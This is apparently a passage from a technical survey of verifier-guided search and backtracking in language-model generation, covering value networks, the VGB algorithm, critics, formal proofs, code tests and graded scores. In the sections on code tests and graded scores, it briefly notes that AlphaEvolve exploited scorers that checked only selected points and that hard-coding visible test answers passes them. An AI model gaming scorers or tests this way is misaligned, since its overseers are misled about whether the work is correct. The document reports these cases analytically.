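When nobody knows a fast, exact step check, a program can still use an estimate. Most step checkers in practice are neural networks trained on earlier attempts. They usually estimate each partial answer's *value*, which is the probability that the generator would reach a correct answer by completing the partial answer at random. A dead end has value 0. For tasks with graded answers, the value is the average weight of the finished answers.

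### What exact values would give

Let $V(y_{1:h})$ be the value of a partial answer with $h$ steps, and suppose a program knows it exactly. It can then choose each next step with probability

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1 because the value of a partial answer is the average value of its continuations, weighted by the generator's probabilities. When we multiply them over all the steps, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the generator's own distribution restricted to correct answers. The program never enters a dead end, and the number of draws it needs depends on the coverage of single steps instead of whole answers.

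In the earlier example of three-bit strings with at least one 0, a first bit of 0 has value 1 and a first bit of 1 has value 3/4. The program therefore starts with 0 with probability 4/7, which matches the share of correct strings that start with 0 (four of seven). Tokenwise rejection sampling checks only whether a string can still be completed, so it starts with 0 half the time.

Always taking the step with the highest value can go wrong even when every value is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with graded rewards. In a 20-bit version, every string that starts with 1 earns 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The first bit 1 has value 1/512 and the first bit 0 has value 1/1,024, so a greedy program picks 1 and earns 1/512. Beam search with 100 partial answers also earns 1/512. A program that samples steps in proportion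 to their value picks 0 a third of the time, and it then always earns the full reward if it keeps sampling this way.

### How a network learns values

To train a value network, a programmer collects rollouts, takes partial answers from them and records how each rollout ended. The network learns to predict the outcome from the partial answer by minimising the squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions would converge to the exact values. In practice, the predictions can be wrong because the data are limited, the network may be unable to represent the values, and training may stop before reaching the best fit.

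This method also has the weakness of rollouts. For the 20-bit secret string, 10,000 rollouts have about a 1% chance of including a success. If none succeeds, the network learns to predict 0 everywhere. Its average squared error is then about one in a million, but its predictions are useless for search. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples given only a bound on this kind of error, which measures the difference between the estimated and true values. Their positive results instead assume a bound on the ratio between the two.

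### Small errors that grow with length

Even a small error in the ratio can matter for long answers. Suppose a generator picks each letter of a string from a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The value network correctly identifies every dead end, but it overestimates the value of each partial answer ending in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no estimate is more than 10% too high.

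The program should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%. This raises the average number of a's from 50 to 52.4 in a string of 100 letters, about half a standard deviation, and from 5,000 to 5,238 in a string of 10,000 letters, nearly five standard deviations. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length $H$, while the standard deviation grows only as $\sqrt H$, so their ratio grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt H$.

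Rohatgi and colleagues measure the bias by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance, which can be at most 1, is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. All the strings are still correct, so the bias matters only if the program should produce varied answers, such as test cases that cover different situations.

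The errors accumulate because the intermediate values no longer cancel. They would cancel if each estimate equalled the weighted average of the estimates one step later, since the estimates would then be the exact values for a slightly different target. Training a network to learn each value separately does not guarantee this equality.

### A check that arrives one step late

In the second example of Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator flips a fair coin for each bit, and the target favours strings with many 1s. Each additional 1 multiplies a string's weight by $e\approx2.72$, so 73% of the bits should be 1 on average. The estimate for a partial answer is the exact value of the partial answer one step earlier:

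$$\widehat V(y_{1:h})=V(y_{1:h-1}).$$

This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the truth. But it doesn't depend on the newest bit, so the program gives 0 and 1 the same score and chooses between them by coin toss. Only half the bits are 1, the same as without a value network.

The late information is still useful to a program that can go back. Suppose the checker for the 20-bit secret reports whether all the bits except the newest are right. A program that only moves forward guesses every bit blindly, and needs about a million attempts if it starts over after each failure. If the program instead erases the wrong bit and the one after it, each mistake adds two draws, and it finds the whole string after about 60 draws on average.

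### VGB, a random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking) to correct such errors. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to problems such as satisfiability. VGB starts from the empty answer and repeats these steps:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current partial answer for this round.
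2. Otherwise, give the option of erasing the last step a weight equal to the current estimate, $\widehat V(y_{1:h})$.
3. Give each possible next step a weight of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{h+1}\mid y_{1:h})\,\widehat V(y_{1:h+1})$.
4. Choose among all these moves with probability proportional to weight.

VGB can't erase a step from an empty answer or add one to a finished answer. For finished answers, it uses the final verifier's result instead of an estimate. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the current answer if that answer is finished and otherwise runs the walk again.

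In the three-letter example, overrating a partial answer that ends in a makes VGB 10% more inclined to enter it, but also 10% more inclined to leave it by erasing the a. To see that such errors cancel exactly, give the link between each partial answer and the one before it the weight

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,\widehat V(y_{1:h}).$$

The VGB rule amounts to choosing among the links at the current position in proportion to these weights. In the long run, such a random walk spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished answer has only one link, whose weight is the generator's probability for that answer times its true score, so the walk visits finished answers in the proportions that the target distribution requires. Wrong estimates inside the tree affect how long the walk takes to settle, but not the final proportions among finished answers.

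Going back takes time. If the estimates are exact, the forward weights add up to the backward weight, so the walk is as likely to erase a step as to add one. The walk then takes about 10,000 moves on average to reach a finished 100-step answer, compared with 100 for a program that only moves forward.

### What VGB guarantees

The main theorem assumes that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value and that the final verifier is callable. The number of moves needed to get within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the target is then about

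$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\ln(1/\delta),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The walk is at a finished answer at that point with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, so the program may need on the order of $H$ runs, or $H^3$ moves in total. A version that lingers at finished answers reduces the total to about $H^2$. In the example of the late check, $\varepsilon$ is 1, which multiplies the number of moves by 16 but leaves the growth with length polynomial.

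The theorem assumes that the network's estimate of a partial answer's value is within a fixed factor of the true value. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, a dead end (a partial answer with no correct completion) has value 0, so its estimate must also be 0. The estimates can therefore be inaccurate for valid partial answers, but they must identify every dead end. Someone who needs only one correct answer could use such a network as a perfect step checker and never backtrack. The theorem is more useful for graded answers and for sampling correct answers in the right proportions.

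A second theorem requires the ratios $\widehat V/V$ and $V/\widehat V$ to be at most $1+\varepsilon$ only on average, over partial answers drawn from the target distribution, and it doesn't need a callable verifier. The number of moves rises to about $H^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$, and the guarantee is weaker. Apart from a share $\delta$ of the target's probability, VGB produces each answer with at least

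$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times its target probability. With 100 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this factor is about 1 in 58,000. It shrinks polynomially with length, so best-of-k on VGB's outputs would need polynomially many runs, but the numbers are too large to be a practical budget.

### Backtracking on brackets and Python tests

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at the first finished answer, which saves time but can bias the output. In one synthetic task, values were hard to learn at many positions but easy at others, so the network often detected mistakes late. VGB found correct answers faster than forward-only sampling on this task, and its advantage grew with length.

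Another task, the Dyck grammar, was to complete strings of balanced brackets. The generator was a small language model trained on strings of 32 brackets in which square brackets were common and round ones rare. The researchers gave it the first 16 brackets, all round, and trained a value network on 10,000 of its completions. They compared VGB with methods that draw several candidates for each block of text and use the same value network to pick one. With similar numbers of generator calls, no setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

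For the Python task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. Both VGB and forward-only sampling used the final verifier, so the comparison covered only how closely 1,000 correct test cases from each method matched the target distribution. The error in the length distribution was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for forward-only sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. VGB's gains were modest, and it generally needed more computation.

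Botta and colleagues earlier tested a simpler rule on the same kinds of task. When a trained checker rejects the text so far, the program erases the last $B$ tokens, writes $B$ new ones by taking the most probable token each time, and then returns to random sampling. It can do this at most $Q$ times per answer.

One test on the bracket task used beginnings that had led the generator into a mistake. Ordinary sampling completed 33% of these correctly. Erasing one token first raised this to only 37%, but erasing eight raised it to 79%. The text before a mistake may already have made it likely, so a program that goes back only one step often repeats the error. A trained checker was then used to decide when to erase. It was a single linear layer that took the generator's internal state as input and was trained on only 792 strings. With up to four erasures of six tokens each, accuracy reached 92%.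 On 10,000 new beginnings, four erasures of four tokens reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200.

For Python test cases, Botta and colleagues used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how many of 800 requested test cases were both correct and distinct:

| Checker | Correct and distinct |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Random numbers | 66.3% |
| Trained network | 71.4% |
| Exact rules | 71.9% |

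Even the exact checker added only six points, so most of the remaining failures came from the generator. Raising the limit from four erasures to ten didn't help with either checker. The trained checker did better when the program erased text only if the estimated chance of success was below 10%. With the cut-off at 50%, the score was 67.6%, and the program may have used up its four erasures on text that was fine.

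### Critics that reject good steps

False alarms also weaken the polynomial guarantee, which assumed that critics never reject a sound step. Sunkaraneni and colleagues extend it to critics that reject a sound step with probability at most $\gamma$ per call. The chance of failure at one step is then at most

$$(1-\alpha)^k+m\gamma+k^2e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^2}.$$

Only the middle term is new. To derive it, we pick one sound proposal from the pool. The program drops this proposal if any of the $m$ critic calls rejects it, which happens with probability at most $m\gamma$. If the program keeps it, the earlier argument applies unchanged.

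More critic calls reduce the last term but increase the middle one. In the example of an answer with 20 steps, the program had 34 proposals per step and critics that rejected half the unsound ones. Suppose these critics also reject 1% of sound steps, and the program uses no comparators. With 11 calls per proposal, the chance of losing the chosen sound proposal is at most 11%, and the chance that any unsound one survives is at most 1.7%. No other number of calls gives a lower total, but the program can afford a failure rate of only 0.25% per step. (The bound follows a single sound proposal. A pool with several can do better, if the critics don't reject them all for the same reason.)

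The program can avoid this trade-off by making 100 independent critic calls and dropping a proposal only when more than a quarter of them reject it. The chance of losing the chosen sound proposal or keeping any unsound one is then below 0.02%. The program could also drop the critics and rely on comparators, which add no $m\gamma$ term.

Real critics have false-alarm rates much higher than 1%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a critic on complete solutions to MATH problems, and it accepted 94% of the correct solutions and rejected 69% of the wrong ones. If the critic checked each solution five times independently and one rejection were enough to drop it, 73% of the correct solutions would survive, along with 0.3% of the wrong ones. On software patches, a critic based on Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of the correct patches and 96% of the wrong ones, so its rejections were no help.

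The strictness of the filter made little difference in their main software experiment, where critics cast five votes on each patch before the comparisons. Dropping only patches with no favourable votes solved 76.4% of issues, requiring all five votes to be favourable solved 76.0%, and using no critics solved 75.8%.

### When repeated judgments share a mistake

The bounds don't hold if repeated calls aren't independent, for example because every vote is based on the same mistaken summary of the problem. They also fail if votes are independent but more likely to be wrong than right on certain pairs.

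Suppose a comparator picks the sound step 70% of the time on 90% of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other 10%. A single vote is then right 66% of the time on average. A majority of 101 independent votes is still wrong on about 10% of pairs, because the majority picks the wrong step on almost every difficult pair. If the comparator were 66% accurate on every pair, that majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A search that depended on one such majority vote at each of 20 steps would succeed only about 12% of the time, and adding more votes would not help.

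Measured results also level off quickly as votes are added. In the earlier test with eight patches per software issue, Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared all pairs and solved 75.5% of issues with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three, and 75.9% with fifteen, which took nearly five times as many calls as three. At least one correct patch was available for 79.0% of issues, so better choices could have solved more. The experiment didn't measure how strongly the errors were correlated, but results should have kept improving if errors were independent across votes and the comparator was more likely to be right than wrong on every pair.

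Changing how a question is presented can expose some mistakes that repeated checks share. Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed a judge model each pair of patches in both orders and counted a win only if the same patch won both times. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the two verdicts agreed for 74% of pairs. If they had repeated the question in only one order, they would have counted the model's bias toward one position as evidence about the patches.

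This precaution can't correct a comparator that applies the wrong criterion. In CommonGen, a task that requires a sentence containing a given set of concepts, the first of five proposals was correct 80.5% of the time. Using critics and comparators to choose among the five reduced this to 73.0%, because the comparators' criteria didn't match the requirement to include every concept.

### Training models to go back

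So far, the program around the model has decided when to erase text. A model can also learn to abandon a bad line of reasoning itself, but examples of perfect solutions don't teach this well because they contain no mistakes to recover from. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves how large the difference can be on a simple graph.

The graph has $W$ branches, each with $K$ stages and a possible target at the end. Within each stage, $L$ parallel edges join the same two points, so a model coming back meets many edges that lead forward again and only one that leads out. The model chooses its next move from its current edge and direction, without knowing which branch holds the target. Shortest-path examples train it to keep moving forward, but its choices on the way back remain random. After reaching the end of a wrong branch, it repeatedly starts back,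 turns round and returns to the dead end, so finding the target takes time proportional to $WL^K$.

Wei and Kim also analyse reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the target and penalises long walks. The model then visits dead ends during training and learns to leave them directly, which reduces the time to the order of $WK$. In their simulation with 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 parallel edges, the model trained this way needed about 900 moves on average. After training on shortest paths alone, it would need more than 30 billion moves to leave a single wrong branch. That is far worse than the untrained model, which chooses every move at random and would need at most about 52,000 moves to find the target, by a standard bound on random walks.

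Either of two changes removes most of the slowdown. If a program around the model prevents it from using the same edge twice in the same direction, the model trained on shortest paths needs time proportional to $WKL$. Training it instead on the walks of the model trained by reinforcement learning, including the wrong turns, reduces the time to the order of $WK$. The proofs apply to a model that is essentially a table of probabilities, on a graph where every branch looks the same.

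Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, train real language models on failed attempts. Their system, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions and then lets it explore from partial ones. An exact checker labels the results. When a branch fails, the system adds a training example in which the model returns to the point where the branch went wrong. They compared this with training on correct solutions alone:

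| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path in a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

Backtracking is most directly useful in the hidden graph, because the model sees only the exits from its current position and may reach a dead end several moves after the wrong turn. After training on 300 examples, Qwen3-0.6B returned to exactly the right point nearly half the times it backtracked, compared with 23% after training on correct solutions alone.

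Backtracking doesn't account for all the gains on the other tasks. In Blocksworld, the model solved nearly 700 problems that the comparison model didn't, but backtracking helped with only a little over 11% of these. The rest of the improvement probably came from the additional examples of good moves. In Sudoku, training longer on failed branches made backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved, since a model that returns to the right point still has to choose a better step from there. Beresnev and colleagues note that all their tasks are small and have exact checkers, and that the method may not carry over to reasoning in ordinary language, where a checker may be unreliable or detect a mistake only much later.

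## Which tasks give signals along the way and which do not

Formal proof has an exact step checker, which ordinary language lacks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a search starts from a goal and applies one command at a time. Each command either settles the goal or replaces it with new ones. Lean checks each command immediately and rejects any that breaks the rules of logic.

### Legal steps in formal proofs

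A step can be legal but unsound. Suppose the goal is "7 is even or 7 is odd". A proof of either half would be enough, so Lean lets the search replace the goal with either half. If the search picks the left half, the new goal is "7 is even", which is false, so no later command can prove it. Other legal steps do no harm but make no progress, such as rewriting $a+b$ as $b+a$ and then back. No program can decide for every goal whether a proof exists, so a perfect soundness check for all of mathematics is impossible.

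Stating lemmas gives the search intermediate goals that it can check. Take the claim that

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}<2$$

for every $n$. Lean allows a proof by induction, but the obvious attempt gets stuck: if we know only that the sum so far is below 2, the next term might push it over. The proof becomes easy if we first state a stronger lemma, that the sum is at most $2-1/n$. The next term is smaller than $\frac1n-\frac1{n+1}$, so the stronger bound survives each step.

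Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its lemmas before anyone has proved them, and then check each lemma's proof separately. If a theorem follows from five lemmas and a model proves each with probability 1% per attempt, proving them one at a time takes 500 attempts on average. Getting all five proofs right in the same attempt would take 10 billion attempts on average. But a lemma may be false, or as hard to prove as the theorem, and a failed proof doesn't show which. A search can also look for counterexamples, since one is enough to discard a lemma.

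Lean can check the steps of an argument only when someone has written the argument in its language. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used three Google DeepMind systems to study Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. AlphaProof succeeded only with simple proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's library. For other constructions, the researchers compared Deep Think's formula with the actual sizes in several cases, which could show that the formula was wrong but not prove that it was right. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

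### Compilers, types and visible tests

Automatic checks on code catch some mistakes and miss others. Suppose a function must report whether a year is a leap year, and the visible tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that tests only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three, but it is wrong for 1900. A compiler also accepts it because the code is well formed, and a type checker accepts it because it takes a number and returns true or false. The compiler and type checker would catch errors such as a missing bracket or a function that returned text.

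These checks can also reject a sound step. When a programmer renames a function, the program may not compile until they have updated every line that calls it. A search that drops every version that fails to compile would discard the half-finished renaming. The search can avoid this by treating the whole renaming as one step, but the generator then has to get more code right at once. The number of tests passed can also be a misleading measure of progress. An otherwise correct program may fail every test because of one misplaced character. One that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests passes them all.

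Error messages help a model repair a program, as Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for contest problems, such as planning a patrol route for a car with a camera. The search had access to results on public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. With full feedback on each case, the model's next attempt fixed 52% of the programs that had failed on some cases. This fell to 41% without the error messages, and to 36% when the model was given only the number of valid cases and the total score. Reducing the feedback also lowered the final scores by 13 to 42 points, but these drops could be due to chance.

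Tests provide no direction when every program fails all of them. Xu and colleagues designed a search that builds on its best program so far. On one problem, it scored zero in 9 of 18 runs, and in all nine it kept building on programs that had not passed a single public test case. When they made the search wait for a program that passed at least one case before building on it, two of three runs produced a valid program.

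### Graded scores

Many optimisation problems give every candidate a number, so a search can compare imperfect candidates. This helps in the word game Contexto, which hides a word and ranks each guess by its similarity to that word, with rank 1 for the word itself. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) describes a search that keeps the five best candidates and asks a language model for variations on them. The largest rank the search encountered was 79,552. If the game showed only whether each guess was right, finding one word among that many would take about 40,000 blind guesses on average.

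AlphaEvolve works in a similar way on programs. It keeps a collection of them, runs each one to get a score, and has a language model modify the better ones. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, where it usually matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it. They report that it does very well when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps, and sometimes does poorly otherwise.

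One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it doesn't change when a gap shrinks from ten millimetres to one. A score based on the distances between cylinders does change, and it made the search faster and more successful. A perfect arrangement is equally easy to recognise with either score.

The contest problems that Xu and colleagues used also have graded scores. With the same budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, best-of-k tested 96 independent programs and scored 1,426 points on average, while a search that revised its programs in response to feedback tested 54 and scored 1,560. On ten newer contests, however, the revising search scored 73.2% of the best result on each case, and best-of-k scored 75.2%.

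A higher score doesn't always mean a candidate is closer to the best one. Suppose a string of 20 bits scores one point for each 1, except that the string of all 0s scores 21. From almost anywhere, changing a 0 to a 1 raises the score but moves the search further from the best string. *AGAR* (2026), which connects program evolution with reinforcement learning, points out that no equation links a program's score to the scores of the programs that will come from it. The exact values in the previous section were linked by such an equation.

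Progress can also be invisible for a long time. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a search that starts from programs written by a language model and mutates them to solve grid puzzles. On 60 puzzles, the mutations produced four more correct programs, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. Some scores stayed flat for several generations before a sudden jump. Others stayed flat at a high level until the end, which may mean the search was stuck on a good but imperfect program.

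A graded score is also only as good as the program that computes it. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit scorers that tested a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), some perfect scores came from weak tests or a faulty scorer. Language models can be poor substitutes for a scorer. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports that one model, asked repeatedly to score the same program, gave scores across the entire range.

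### Recovering a Boolean circuit step by step

Sometimes a task contains all the information needed to choose the next step, but a model can't process that information reliably. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a benchmark to measure this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. The model has to recover a Boolean circuit that adds up a series of terms modulo 2. Each term is the product of three of the 12 data bits, so there are 220 possible terms, and a separate switch bit turns that term on or off.

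At each step, the model receives the terms recovered so far and 32 rows of inputs and outputs. The next term's switch is on in every row, all later terms are off, and the earlier ones are on or off at random. To find the next term, the model must:

1. calculate the known terms in each row;
2. subtract them from the output, which leaves the value of the next term;
3. find the three data bits that explain those values.

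Each row has ten 1s and two 0s among its 12 data bits. Suppose bits 4 and 9 are 0 in some row, the only active known term is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 0. The known term equals 1, so the next term must also be 1 to bring the total to 0 modulo 2, which means it can't include bit 4 or bit 9. Someone who ignored the known term would conclude that the next term is 0 and rule out the wrong possibilities. When two unknown terms are active, the output matches the next term close to half the time, so a single row reveals almost nothing about that term.

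Koplow and colleagues tested two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more Sol requests at 255 terms failed because the server was overloaded. Without running code, smaller Qwen3 models scored close to chance (1 in 220) with only 31 known terms. Running code brought the best of them back to nearly perfect accuracy.

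The improvement came from running the code. In a further test, two Qwen3 models solved one step with code, then had to solve the next without running any. They could still see the working program and had three chances to revise their answers, but their accuracy was at most 0.4%.

These figures measure coverage at a single step, which running code raises from about 1% to over 95% at 255 terms. A program can also check each step quickly by testing the proposed term against all 32 rows. More than 99% of the time, only the correct term out of the 220 matches every row. With a perfect step checker, even a generator that guessed at random would recover all 255 terms in about 56,000 draws on average. Without one, it would guess all 255 correctly about once in $10^{597}$ attempts.

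### Functions that are easy or hard to reverse

Suppose a function adds 1 to every digit of a number, with 9 becoming 0, and then reverses the order of the digits. Given the output 482, we can work backwards one digit at a time to the input 173, using the function's code to check each digit. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the inputs of string functions from their outputs and code. On unfamiliar functions of the same difficulty, it answered about 90% correctly and usually worked backwards through the code.

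On harder functions, the model often stopped working backwards and tried whole strings one after another, frequently until it ran out of tokens. When the input and output had different lengths, its accuracy fell to 6%. Adding functions with exactly one solution to the training data nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder problems, and its accuracy improved substantially. A model may therefore fail to use a step-by-step method even when one exists.

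Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the original text. SHA-256, for example, turns any text into 256 bits. The final check on a guess at a secret text is to run the function on the guess and compare the result with the known output. A guess with one wrong letter normally matches about 128 of the bits, and so does a guess with every letter wrong, so the number of matching bits doesn't show how close a guess is.

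A secret of 20 random lowercase letters has $2\times10^{28}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 630 million years. The complete code of SHA-256 is public, but nobody knows a fast way to check part of a guess, and the same is true of encryption keys.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A language model can solve some problems that give very little signal. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If this determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible close to every point, and the conjecture claimed that another polynomial map must then reverse it everywhere.

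In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5:

$$\begin{aligned}F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but the map sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$, to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. No map can send that point back to all three, so this one has no inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gave a machine-checked confirmation within about a day.

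In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao called verifying the counterexample "extremely quick" and thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. A general map of this size has 360 coefficients. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) counts 1,329 equations that they must satisfy for the determinant to be constant. Even if each coefficient could only be $-1$, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{172}$ maps to try, and the search would miss the counterexample because some of its coefficients are larger.

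Grading candidates by how close their determinant is to a constant would not solve this, because reversible maps can also get a perfect score. For example, the map that leaves every point where it is has a determinant of exactly 1. A search would need some way to avoid the many reversible maps like this one.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he shows how to derive essentially the same map by hand. He sets the third component to $x+x^2y+x^3z$, which factors as $x(1+xy+x^2z)$. No component of a reversible polynomial map can factor like this, so any polynomial map with this third component and a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant must be a counterexample.

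He then requires the other two components to contain $z$ only to the first power. This leaves the determinant with three parts, containing $z^2$, $z$ and no $z$, and he can deal with them in that order. The first condition determines the form of some unknown polynomials, the second leaves only three unknown numbers, and the third fixes those numbers and gives a determinant of $-\tfrac19$. A bad choice can fail at any of these stages, so there are checks along the way within this family of maps.

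Those checks don't guarantee success, because a choice can pass one condition and still make the next impossible. Van den Essen had already seen a counterexample when he made what looked like the simplest choice each time. Tao also explains the map in hindsight, by dividing the goal into three properties and building towards each separately. The third property still depends on what he calls a miracle, for which he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

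Mathematical knowledge helps a search mainly by raising the probability $p$ that one attempt succeeds. Suppose a model knows enough to concentrate on a family in which one attempt in 1,000 gives a counterexample. Best-of-k then needs 1,000 attempts on average, each followed by a quick calculation, and no step checker. A generator that chose coefficients at random would still have almost no chance. Fable may have tested partial ideas while it reasoned, so the discovery doesn't show that it worked without intermediate checks.

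A small hint can have a similar effect. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite plane of $q^2$ points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve's constructions left out only about $q\log q$ points. The researchers then gave it the hint that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually matched the number in the hint.

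One famous success doesn't show how often a model will search in the right place. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on 200 randomly sampled published conjectures, and the models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. This suggests that models can settle many open questions without being given a separate check for each step, though the sample probably includes many conjectures that few people have worked on.

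### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* calls this the "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five properties that make training easier:

- people agree on what counts as a good solution;
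- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- solutions receive a graded score, so that it is easy to rank them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, which worked on problems such as fitting 11 hexagons of equal size into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This problem has all five properties. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

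Reversing SHA-256 and opening the silent lock both have the first four properties but lack the fifth, a graded score. The cylinder problem shows how much difference such a score can make. But a graded score isn't always enough, because it can lead a search away from the best answer. It isn't always necessary either. The Jacobian counterexample fits Wei's prediction even though an obvious score for candidate maps would reward the wrong ones.

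If "possible to solve" means only that an answer exists, the law predicts that AI will find the secret text behind a SHA-256 output. The prediction is more plausible if the phrase means that some practical method can find the answer, but it then assumes that an efficient search exists, which a final check alone can't establish.

The law is also mainly about training, whereas the bounds in the earlier sections apply to a fixed generator. Wei notes that most benchmarks mark each answer only right or wrong, but that averaging over many problems still gives a graded measure of a model's performance. Training can use successes on easier problems to improve the model's proposals on harder ones, which raises coverage without changing the final verifier. This may explain why ease of verification has predicted progress so well in mathematics and programming, where problems span many levels of difficulty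 and share methods.

The same applies to tree search. In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend it for tasks with reliable final verification, and report that methods based on Monte Carlo tree search often improve on single answers by 10–40% in mathematics and programming. In those fields, rollouts succeed often enough to guide the search. With SHA-256, a model could practise on secrets of three or four letters and check every answer instantly, but no known method it could learn from them would make a secret of 20 random letters easier to find.

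## What experiments show about finding and recognising correct answers

A search can fail because the generator never writes a correct answer, or because it writes one and the program doesn't recognise it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how often each happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues with hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, independently wrote eight patches for each issue.

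A selector made up of critics and comparators then chose one patch per issue without access to the hidden test results. Before picking the better of two patches, a comparator had to write down a likely cause of the failure and whether each patch would fix it.

| | Issues solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, in a separate run | 335 | 67.0% |
| Average of the eight patches | 342 | 68.4% |
| Selector | 382 | 76.4% |
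| Perfect selector | 395 | 79.0% |

The selector failed on 118 issues. On 105 of them (89%), none of the eight patches was correct, so better selection could have solved only the other 13. Sampling more patches would have helped even less, since generating sixteen per issue raised the share of issues with at least one correct patch only to 79.2%.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues summarise a selector by the share of the possible gain that it recovers:

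$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{selector}-\text{one attempt}}{\text{perfect selector}-\text{one attempt}}.$$

With the separate run as the baseline, recovery is 9.4/12.0, or 78.3%. The average of the eight patches is a fairer baseline because it is what a random choice among them would achieve. With that baseline, recovery is 8.0/10.6, or 75.5%.

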